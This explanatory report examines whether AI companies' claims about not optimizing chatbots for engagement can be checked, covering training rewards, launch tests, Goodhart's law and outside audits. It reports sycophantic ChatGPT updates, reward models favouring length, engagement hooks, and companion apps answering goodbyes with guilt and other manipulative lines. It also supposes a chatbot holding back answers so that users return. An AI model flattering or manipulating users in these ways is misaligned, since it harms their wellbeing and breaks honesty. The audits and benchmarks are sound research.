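# Verifying AI companies' claims about what their products are optimized for

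## What AI companies say their chatbots are optimized for

Companies keep changing their AI chatbots after release, sometimes every few weeks. Each change makes some behaviours more common and others less common, and the company has to decide which changes count as improvements. A chatbot's optimization target is the quantity that these decisions increase, whether or not anyone announces it. It might be the share of correct answers, the number of paying subscribers, or the minutes people spend chatting.

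Since 2025 several companies have told the public what their chatbots are optimized for, or more often what they are not. They usually deny optimizing for time and attention, which is a worry people carried over from social media. Critics have long accused the big platforms of tuning their recommender systems (the software that chooses and ranks what a user sees) to hold attention and so sell more advertising. A chatbot maker's denial is a factual claim about its own internal decisions. People outside the company can try to check that claim, and its wording matters a good deal when they do.

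In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on August 4, 2025, OpenAI wrote that instead of measuring success by "time spent or clicks", it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time spent in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", because it sees this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. The phrase "care more" is also a comparison, which leaves some room for time spent to count.

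OpenAI made a more categorical promise on January 16, 2026, when it announced that it would test ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists the company's ads principles, including "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also states that OpenAI optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user and that ads do not influence them. SpaceDaily read the sentence about time as an apparent reference to Meta, TikTok and YouTube. By the end of August 2026, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI wrote in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its ads principles still guided it and that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong". It did not publish those measures or repeat the sentence about time. Leaving the sentence out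 does not retract it, so the January wording is still the claim to test.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, argued in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) that even ads kept separate from the answers would create "an incentive to optimize for engagement", meaning the time people spend with Claude and how often they return. It added that the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and to be open about its reasons if it ever had to revisit that choice. This promise covers how the company earns money, not whether it uses time spent or return visits in its training, product tests or staff goals. Its closest statement on that is "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer", which is hard to take quite literally because Anthropic earns some of its money from subscriptions, and subscribers who lose interest stop paying.

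In July 2026 Anthropic added a dashboard that shows people their own usage and lets them set quiet hours or a reminder to take a break. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the feature. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* quotes Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, as saying the company built it "not in a way that encourages them to spend more time with it". OpenAI had introduced break reminders a year earlier. Anyone can see and use these features, but they don't show which metrics each company was trying to raise elsewhere in its product.

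Microsoft's denial is the broadest. When it announced new features for its Copilot assistant in October 2025, the company said it was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". Six months earlier, the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, had told a reporter that his team tracked daily and weekly users and "usage intensity", but that he focused the team on the rate of successful sessions (Reuters, *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*).

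Google does not appear to have made a comparable promise about its Gemini app. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* describes a chatbot that is turning into a personal assistant and sets out the aim of building tools in line with the company's AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that AI could repeat the mistakes of social media, as reported in Windows Central's *Google DeepMind's CEO says AI could repeat the toxic pitfalls*, but he was talking about the industry and made no commitment about Gemini. Google highlights the app's usage to investors. In early 2026 its chief executive reported "significantly higher engagement per user" for the Gemini app, in Google's *Q4 earnings call*, and in July he reported a 40% rise in the number of people making videos in the app each day, in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

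Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal AI agent called Muse in 2026. Meta's earlier essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, promised agents that would free up time for the things people enjoy. The launch announcement, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), promises that Muse does not share conversations with Meta's ad systems, but makes no promise about engagement. During the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) antitrust case against Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that the company does not "optimize directly" for time spent on its social apps, as quoted in techyes' *Meta doesn’t ‘optimize directly’ for time spent on its platform*. The word "directly" leaves open whether Meta optimizes for it indirectly.

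The remaining two companies have denied less. Elon Musk's company xAI presents its chatbot Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", a claim about the content of its answers. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, sells something closer to a pastime, so it would sound odd for the company to deny optimizing for time spent. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNN (2025) that he saw a bright future for it in interactive AI entertainment, and he has put average use at 80 minutes a day. That compares with 70 for Instagram and 84 for YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. When regulators pressed the company over teenagers, it limited chat time for users under 18 to two hours a day as a transitional step, Fortune (2025) reported.

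### Measures of engagement

"Engagement" has no fixed meaning in these statements. An engagement metric is any measure of how much people use a product, and one common metric can rise while another falls.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes or seconds of use, either per person or added up over everyone |
| Session length | Time from opening the product to leaving it |
| Sessions per user | Average number of separate visits per person in a given period |
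| Daily active users | Number of different people who use the product on a given day (weekly and monthly versions exist) |
| Return rate, or retention | Share of users who come back within a day, week or month |

Google's HEART framework, which a witness cited in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) after a hearing on chatbots, lists happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success as separate measures. A company using these categories could truthfully say it ignores engagement while it works hard on retention. Anthropic counts frequent return as engagement and warns that it may diverge from helpfulness, while OpenAI treats frequent return as a sign of helpfulness. People come back to tools because they are useful, but also out of habit or loneliness, and the return rate alone doesn't show why.

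The choice of metric matters because a company that optimizes only for return visits can also increase the total time people spend with its product, even if that isn't its aim. Weekly time spent is the number of sessions multiplied by their average length. Suppose someone uses a chatbot three times a week for 20 minutes each time, and after a redesign uses it every day for 12 minutes. The company can correctly say that sessions are 40% shorter, but weekly use has risen from 60 minutes to 84.

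Even a single metric can be hard to interpret. In early 2024, after Musk had publicized a figure for "user seconds" on the social network X, Fortune (2024) noted that nobody else used the measure and that it was unclear whether it was cumulative across all users. If casual users leave and devoted ones stay, average time per user rises even though the platform is shrinking.

### Where a product acquires its target

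A metric that a company tracks becomes an optimization target only when it affects what a model learns in training, which version of a product the company releases, or what employees try to achieve.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how the company trains its models. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They train it to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt and writes several responses, and reward signals give each response a score. The training software then adjusts the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats over many prompts. Because people cannot score so many responses by hand, developers often train a second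 model, called a reward model, to predict the scores people would give.

There is usually more than one reward signal. OpenAI's list covers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them, and it ends with "and so on". The company combines these signals with different weights. In the simplest case the total reward for a response is

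R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight the company gives it. Training pushes the average of R upward.

The weights a company gives its training signals can change which answers training favours. Suppose a blunt answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the blunt answer scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.66. The signals are the same in both cases, so a company could publish a truthful list of them without revealing which kind of answer its training favours. Training can also affect how long people spend with a chatbot even if time spent isn't on the list, because a signal for user approval may favour a warmer, chattier model that people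 talk to for longer.

OpenAI says that after training, a candidate model goes through automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experienced staff and safety checks, and then an A/B test with a small number of users. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the version. The company then either releases the new version to everyone or drops it. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and "usage patterns", which it does not define.

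Repeated launch decisions can optimize a product for something that isn't in any reward signal. Suppose a company tests two versions at a time and always keeps the one with longer sessions, which are on average 1% longer. After 20 launches, sessions will be about 22% longer, even though nobody trained a model to prolong conversations. Zuckerberg was denying this kind of selection when he said he did not want a team to release a version of an algorithm just because people spent 20 more seconds with it. The outcome also depends on how people judge the test results. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, after giving good A/B test results more weight than the doubts of some expert testers.

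Goals for staff have a looser but broader influence, affecting which features people propose, which experiments they run and which reward signals they think worth building. Suleyman's successful sessions are one such goal. xAI reportedly had a different one, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent conversing with Grok. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Washington Post, early 2026) that Musk had championed this metric in meeting after meeting, according to two people familiar with the matter. The reporters also obtained and verified source code from Grok's website containing instructions for its companion characters. One instruction was to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

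The instructions are stronger evidence than the recollections because they come from the product itself, but they support a slightly different claim, that someone at xAI wanted these characters to hold attention. They do not show that xAI rewarded longer conversations in training or chose between versions of Grok by measuring how long people used them.

### Why the location matters

A denial can therefore be true of how a company trains its models but false of how it chooses which versions to launch. If none of OpenAI's reward signals measures time, an engineer who works on training could repeat the company's January 2026 sentence in good faith. If the "usage patterns" in its A/B tests include minutes per user, and versions with more minutes tend to win, the sentence would be wrong about the product as a whole. The sentence could also be true of both training and launches and still mislead,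 if return rates decide launches and time spent rises with them. OpenAI's public statements are compatible with all of these possibilities. An unqualified "we do not optimize" is most naturally read as covering the whole company, and it seems fair to hold OpenAI to that.

Anthropic's argument rests on incentives. Under a flat subscription fee, a person who chats for three hours a day brings in no more revenue than one who chats for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. Advertising, by contrast, gives a company a reason to want more conversations in which to place ads. But incentives don't guarantee a company's decisions. A subscription company can still reward its staff for return visits, because people who return tend to renew, and an advertising company can choose not to maximize the time people spend chatting. Anthropic has also written that its constitution, a document describing the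 character it wants Claude to have, guides how it trains the model, but this leaves open how the company chooses between two finished versions.

The likely harm to users depends on whether an optimization target is in the model's training or in the company's product decisions. A reward signal that favours approval can distort advice about a medical result or a quarrel, even for someone who uses the chatbot once a month. A goal of more daily users is more likely to lead to reminders, follow-up questions and characters that are hard to leave. Regulators also need to know where the target is, so that they can request the right records and question the right people. By October 2025 the FTC was looking into seven companies, including OpenAI, over their chatbots. A request for training documents would miss a target that existed only in the launch process.

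Investors have reasons both to want high usage and to worry about how companies pursue it. They closely follow usage figures, which the companies supply. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, and OpenAI tells advertisers that it has more than 1 billion weekly users. Google's interest in usage does not depend on selling ads in Gemini, since it had no current plans to do so as of January 2026, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). But pursuing usage can be expensive later. Meta took a $9.89 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for its settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). If a company says its chatbot is not built for engagement, shareholders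 have reason to ask whether its growth forecasts assume the same.

### What outsiders normally see

Anyone can read the announcements and use the product. Researchers can also run a behavioural audit, which infers facts about a system from its outputs. For instance, they can send a chatbot thousands of prompts and count how often it flatters users or encourages them to keep talking. Market research firms estimate app downloads. Occasionally, people find a chatbot's instructions in a website's code, as happened with Grok.

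AI companies keep their reward signals and the weights given to them private, along with A/B test results, the reasons for each launch and the goals that managers set. This material mostly becomes public when a company is forced to disclose it or someone leaks it. During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. An employee may also take documents to the press or a regulator, which is how Facebook's internal research became public in 2021.

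OpenAI's May 2025 account is unusually detailed for a voluntary disclosure, but it omits much of the information needed to check it. OpenAI disclosed that the April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believes the update's changes together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The account does not give the weight of either signal, the number of people in the A/B test, or the usage figures staff had when they decided to launch.

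## Turning a claim into something that can be checked

Nobody can check the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" until they have decided what would make it false. It helps to decide early, because a company that picks the reading after the documents arrive will probably find one that fits. A testable version of the claim specifies five things:

1. The product and the period. Companies change their metrics, so a claim may hold for one version of a chatbot and fail for the version released six months later.
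2. The place of optimization, which can be the model's training, the company's launch decisions or the goals it sets for staff.
3. The metric, including its unit, such as minutes per session or minutes per week.
4. The strength of the claim. The company might mean that time is not a goal for any team, that it does not measure time, that time plays no part in launch decisions, or that no reward in training depends on it.
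5. The record that would show the claim to be false, such as a list of team goals or a report on an A/B test. If nobody can name one, the claim isn't ready to test.

People who work on social media feeds already draw distinctions of this kind. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, separates four senses in which a platform can "maximize" a metric. The metric can be a headline goal for a team or the whole company. It can be used to judge a team's work over six to twelve months, by comparing users who received the team's new features with a group that did not. It can help decide whether to launch a single feature after a test of a week or two. Or it can be a term in the formula that ranks posts, whose nearest equivalent in a chatbot is a reward signal. The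 comparison over six to twelve months is easy to miss, because a team could have respectable reasons for launching each feature and still earn bonuses for the total time that those features led users to spend on the platform.

### Two claims, reading by reading

OpenAI's sentence names both a product and a metric, which most such statements don't. It gives no time period, so the natural reading is that it applies from January 16, 2026 until OpenAI withdraws it. It appears in a list of principles about ads, but its wording doesn't limit it to the versions of ChatGPT that show ads.

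The statement to test is Anthropic's claim that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". In Anthropic's post, it follows examples about researching running shoes and comparing mortgage rates, so read narrowly, it means that no merchant or advertiser pays to influence what Claude recommends. Many readers will also take it as a promise that Anthropic doesn't tune Claude for engagement.

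| Reading | What outsiders can observe | Record that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: more time spent is not a goal for any team | Executives' remarks, job adverts | Team goals or bonus criteria that include minutes of use |
| OpenAI: the company does not measure time spent | Break reminders in long sessions, which already contradict this reading | Any internal chart of minutes per user |
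| OpenAI: longer use never counts in favour of a launch | Whether use per person rises after updates | An A/B test report that lists longer use among the reasons to release |
| OpenAI: no training reward depends on time | Whether the model drags conversations out | A reward signal that takes minutes or conversation length as an input |
| Anthropic: nobody pays to influence Claude's answers | Sponsored links, lopsided product recommendations | A contract that ties payment to recommendations |
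| Anthropic: no reward or launch decision favours longer or more frequent use | Flattery, needless follow-up questions | A reward signal or test report that credits minutes or return visits |
| Anthropic: only helpfulness shapes the answers | Nothing decisive | None, until Anthropic defines "helpful" |

The "not measured" reading is the easiest to rule out. ChatGPT has to time sessions to show reminders during long ones. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its dashboard would soon show people how much time they had spent using Claude, so it can't claim not to measure time either. Measuring time doesn't contradict either company's statements, but it means an investigator can reasonably ask for the figures.

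Most of the observations in the middle column are weak evidence. For example, conversations may get longer because a model is flattering people, or because people have started bringing it harder problems. A single document from the right-hand column could show that the company's claim is false under a given reading. If no such document is found, how much that supports the company depends on how thorough the search was.

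### How one metric can raise another

Even a precise denial that a product is optimized for time spent can fail to cover a rise in use that comes from more frequent visits. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's users are active an average of 4.0 days a week and spend 15 minutes on it each active day, or 60 minutes a week. The company targets only return rate, and after a year of launches the average rises to 4.4 days. If users still spend 15 minutes per active day, weekly use rises 10% to 66 minutes, although the company never targeted time spent. Weekly use would stay at 60 minutes only if time per active day fell to about 13.6 minutes.

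In practice the link can be tighter than this arithmetic suggests. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, explains that return visits are hard to optimize directly because they are sparse, come late, and can be credited only partly to any one recommendation. Its solution is to identify and reward behaviours within a session, such as saving items, that tend to precede a lasting rise in visits. A company that uses this method to increase return visits is therefore rewarding what people do during each visit.

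On social media, the time people spend and how often they return have tended to rise and fall together. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms kept some users on feeds sorted mainly by date for long periods, and that those users spent less time and came back less often. A chatbot that answers faster could reduce time spent without reducing how often people return. Frequency may also matter more than session length. In a study of young adults, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), people who considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots differed from others in how often they used them and in how their use had changed over time, but not significantly in session length. These self-reports can't show whether frequent use causes the feeling of dependence, but they suggest that a promise about long sessions could miss much of the problem.

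### Does return show usefulness or habit?

OpenAI argues that its goals are aligned with its users', since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more and will keep subscribing. Two social media cases cited by Cunningham and colleagues give this some support, because they suggest that over long periods people drift away from things they don't value. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time within three weeks, then more than recovered it within three months.

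Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They work at Meta, and they propose using the probability of return, in place of likes or watch time, to infer what is useful to people. The rate at which someone opens an app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′))]

where μ is a base rate and the sum runs over all earlier visits t′. Each visit makes another more likely in two ways, through impulse (α₁) and through usefulness (α₂), and both effects fade, at speeds β₁ and β₂. The model makes impulse fade faster. A burst of visits soon after the last one therefore points to impulse, while visits that continue weeks later point to usefulness. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two, and they confirmed it on simulated data. But the result depends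 on the assumption that impulse fades quickly, and they acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. In this model a habit that lasts for months would look like usefulness.

Critics start from the observation that people often do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, an impulsive self keeps the user scrolling with probability p after each item, whatever the considered self wants. Someone who has had enough will then see another p/(1−p) items on average, which is one item if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. The platform records a longer session but can't tell whether it was more satisfying. This happens even if the people running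 the platform want only to make its users happy.

This argument counts against session length more than against return, because Kleinberg and colleagues leave the decision to open the app to the considered self. To extend it to return, critics have to show that people also come back against their own wishes. For social media, there is good evidence that they do. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The economists paid some participants to cut their social media use for three weeks. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using it 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is a sign of habit. Others were allowed to set daily limits on their own apps; 89% did so without any reward, and use fell by 16%. The economists estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account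 for 31% of social media use. They add that habit alone need not harm anyone, since it can reflect learning, and that people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it.

The closest evidence on chatbots comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship with the user, and had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet those versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People rated them no more helpful, and participants'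 emotional and social health did not improve. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, though for 45% wanting and liking rose together. Because the sessions were scheduled, the study did not measure whether people would have come back unprompted.

Asking people what they want doesn't entirely solve the problem. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) assume in *Recommendation and Temptation* that people give more weight to lasting value when rating an item than when choosing it, and they use the difference to estimate how tempting each item is. But they mention that one of them ordered the DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The philosophy paper *Recommended Selves* (2026) draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that choices must be read alongside other sources, including introspection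 and discussion.

How often users return is probably a decent sign of usefulness for a tool that fixes spreadsheets and a much worse one for a companion character. A company that relies on this measure could test it by checking whether its launches that raised the return rate also raised the share of users who later said they had got what they came for.

### Intended and effective targets

An intended target is a quantity that people at a company set out to raise. An effective target is one that their decisions favour, whether or not anyone meant them to. A side effect is a change in a quantity that did not influence the decisions.

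In the invented example, return rate is the intended target and the extra six minutes look like a side effect. But if staff usually break ties in return rate by picking the version with longer use, because its charts look better, then time spent is an effective target too, even though everyone involved could sincerely deny aiming at it. Time spent is a side effect only if the company would have made the same choices if time spent had moved the other way and everything else had stayed the same. An auditor could check this in a sample of past launches, especially those in which return rate and time spent moved in opposite directions.

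Zuckerberg's phrase "optimize directly" leaves room for an effective target, but an unqualified "we do not optimize" should rule one out. A pure side effect would not make OpenAI's sentence false, but a company that has watched weekly minutes rise for two years and changed nothing cannot call the increase unexpected.

### Goodhart's law

Return rate might be a good sign of usefulness today and a poor one after a company has spent two years trying to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version of Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it.

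*Embedded Agency*, a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four ways this can happen, all of which return rate can illustrate. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the versions with the highest return rate owe part of their score to luck or habit. In extremal Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range where the correlation held. Someone who moves from monthly to weekly use has probably found the tool useful, but that is less clear for someone who moves from 20 visits a day to 40. In causal Goodhart, a company raises the measure without advancing the goal, such as by sending notifications that bring people back to the same answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that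 are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, the system manipulates the measure, as a chatbot would if it learned to hold back part of an answer so that people had to return.

How much damage this does depends on what else is in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal (here, usefulness) and ξ is everything else that affects return, such as habit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b, then the average usefulness of versions scoring above a high threshold m is about

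(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

If a is 3, b is 1 and the two are independent, this comes to three quarters of m, so selecting for return still helps users a good deal. The result can be very different if ξ has a heavy tail, that is, if a few designs raise return enormously for reasons other than usefulness. Those designs then make up most of the top scorers, and in one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, usefulness falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Whether chatbots have such designs has to be tested, and the companies' own experiments would be the best place to look. A plausible candidate is a character that people find painful to leave.

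### Wording that escapes testing

No usage figure could contradict OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for what is "most helpful to you". OpenAI could interpret longer conversations as a sign that people find them more helpful, and shorter ones as a sign that ChatGPT solves problems faster. "Healthy engagement" has the same weakness because it sets no level at which engagement becomes unhealthy.

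Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is more specific in places. It expresses the hope that Claude will be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, which gives outsiders nothing to measure. But it also defines acceptable reliance as the kind a person would endorse on reflection, and researchers could ask people about that. The timing of the question would matter. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for chatbots optimized for long-term well-being, argues that when people seek personal advice, the answer they want during the conversation often differs from the one that serves them best. A thumbs-up straight after the answer would therefore be a poor test of "helpful". A better definition might be the share of randomly chosen users who say, a month later, that the answer helped them.

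Companies can be precise when they want to be. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a technical report from Meta, describes a chatbot model "optimized for social engagement" on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, over 15 development cycles in 15 months. A denial could be just as concrete. For example, OpenAI could write:

> During 2027, OpenAI did not count an increase in minutes, messages or active days per user as a reason for any ChatGPT launch. It used none of these measures as an input to a reward signal in training, and no team had a goal to raise them.

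This invented wording lets a company monitor time spent as a warning sign and only rules out counting an increase as a success. It also covers both return rate and time spent. OpenAI might not agree to the part about active days, because it treats frequent return as a sign of usefulness. It could instead say that return rate influences its launches, and publish what happens to weekly minutes per user.

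## Testing the product from outside

Even a precise denial has to be checked, and the easiest evidence to get is the product itself. Researchers can run a behavioural audit without internal documents or help from the company. The audit shows them how the product behaves, but that isn't enough to establish what the company optimizes for.

### How researchers build an audit

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how readily ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking. The researchers took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, an existing test, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. An AI model, Kimi K2, played the user and continued each conversation for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. The team also ran the same openings through the API, the interface developers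 use to reach a model. Testing two versions of ChatGPT both ways produced 56 conversations.

Two research assistants and a GPT-5 model then graded every reply for four bad behaviours, such as sycophancy and escalating the drama, and four good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. The two people agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours), and each agreed more closely with the model than with the other person. The main results were the same whichever grader the team used.

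On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as its successor ChatGPT-5, which still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply. An audit suits this kind of comparison because both versions get the same script and the same graders. Long conversations also revealed a difference that a single-reply test would have missed. The two versions suggested outside help about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on.

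Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so auditors also repeat their tests, which is laborious by hand. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) at McGill University automated the whole process in *Online Harms AI Audit*. An attacker model tried, over several turns, to get harmful content out of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, with up to three runs of each test. The judge model came from a company whose products were not audited, so no product judged its own answers. Of 420 attempts, 35% succeeded, but the rate ranged from 2% for a Claude model reached through the API to 67% for the Gemini app. The audit concerned dangerous content rather than retention, but it shows that outsiders can run the same procedure on rival products and find differences much too large to be due to chance.

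### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare many models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 660 prompts covering six kinds of manipulative design, including "user retention". The researchers tested 14 models and had three other AI models grade the replies. On average, the models showed the retention pattern in 77% of replies, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

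These figures are weaker evidence against a company that denies optimizing for engagement than they may appear, because the category is narrower than its name. A reply counts if the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially in a way that misrepresents what it is. No real users took part, so the test could not measure whether anyone stayed longer or came back. The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, so 77% is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday use. Kran and colleagues also tested the models without system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies add in their apps.

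*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. It took 969 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations whose users had agreed to be recorded in return for free access to ChatGPT. About a third of the messages are as users typed them, and AI models rewrote the rest. One of the paper's nine checks is for "engagement hooks", tactics such as cliffhangers that prolong the conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. The others cover flattery, deference, pretending to be human and similar habits.

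Across all nine checks, Grok models went from the highest violation rate of the 26 models tested (67.3% for Grok-3) to the lowest (13.8% for Grok-4.7) in 19 months. GPT-6 Astra violated 19.2% of the checks and Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.6%. Here too the rates overstate everyday behaviour, because the researchers kept only messages that at least one older model had failed on. A model with a low total may still use many engagement hooks, since most of the checks are about something else.

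The Grok result shows how hard it can be to infer a company's goals from its product. According to the Washington Post, Musk had pressed xAI's staff to raise "user active seconds", yet xAI now has the best score on a test partly designed to detect that kind of optimization. The scores could mean that the company changed its goals, or that the metric shaped only Grok's companion characters, which the benchmark did not cover.

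Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hook. *EUDAIMONIA* penalizes needless attempts to keep someone talking. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of three companion platforms, treats a decline in follow-up questions as a failing, because such questions can help a distressed person think through a problem instead of brooding on it. Asking "What happened next?" might be good care in one conversation and a hook in another, and an offer to turn a finished answer into a table is just as ambiguous. The phrase "beyond what users actually asked for" leaves the grader to decide.

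Sycophancy is easier to define. One test in the ELEPHANT benchmark uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. It pairs each post with a version that reverses who was in the wrong. A chatbot that sides with the writer both times is flattering people, so the grader doesn't need to know who was right. Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran 100 of these pairs five times each on seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026).

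### Tracking retention across releases

Huang and colleagues want developers to rerun tests like theirs at every release. Their results show that an overall score can hide a decline on one measure. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better overall than the previous Opus model, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 points higher.

To check denials about engagement, auditors would need a version of this aimed at retention. They could keep a fixed set of conversations and record how often each new release does the following:

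- offers another task after it has fully answered the question
- bluffs when it doesn't know something, where an honest answer might send the user to a competitor
- recommends a paid upgrade although a rival offers the same feature free
- plays along when a lonely user treats it as a partner

Any one of these could rise by accident. But if several rose together over successive releases while the answers got no more accurate, it would be more plausible that the rise came from selection for retention, either in training or through repeated launch decisions.

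Some test conversations should stay secret because developers can train on published ones. *EUDAIMONIA*'s opening messages became public in May 2026, four months before Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out. These two models also came first and second on 229 longer conversations that the researchers had held back, so their good scores don't seem to come from memorizing the public messages.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

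The most direct evidence of chatbots discouraging users from leaving comes from companion apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, people did so 11.5% to 23.2% of the time, and more often in longer conversations. The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

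| App | Replies to a goodbye that were manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included guilt, hinting at something still to come, and role-played physical restraint.

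To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. When participants said goodbye, they received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, about 16 times as many. All five lines prolonged the conversation. Curiosity and anger helped explain the effect, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

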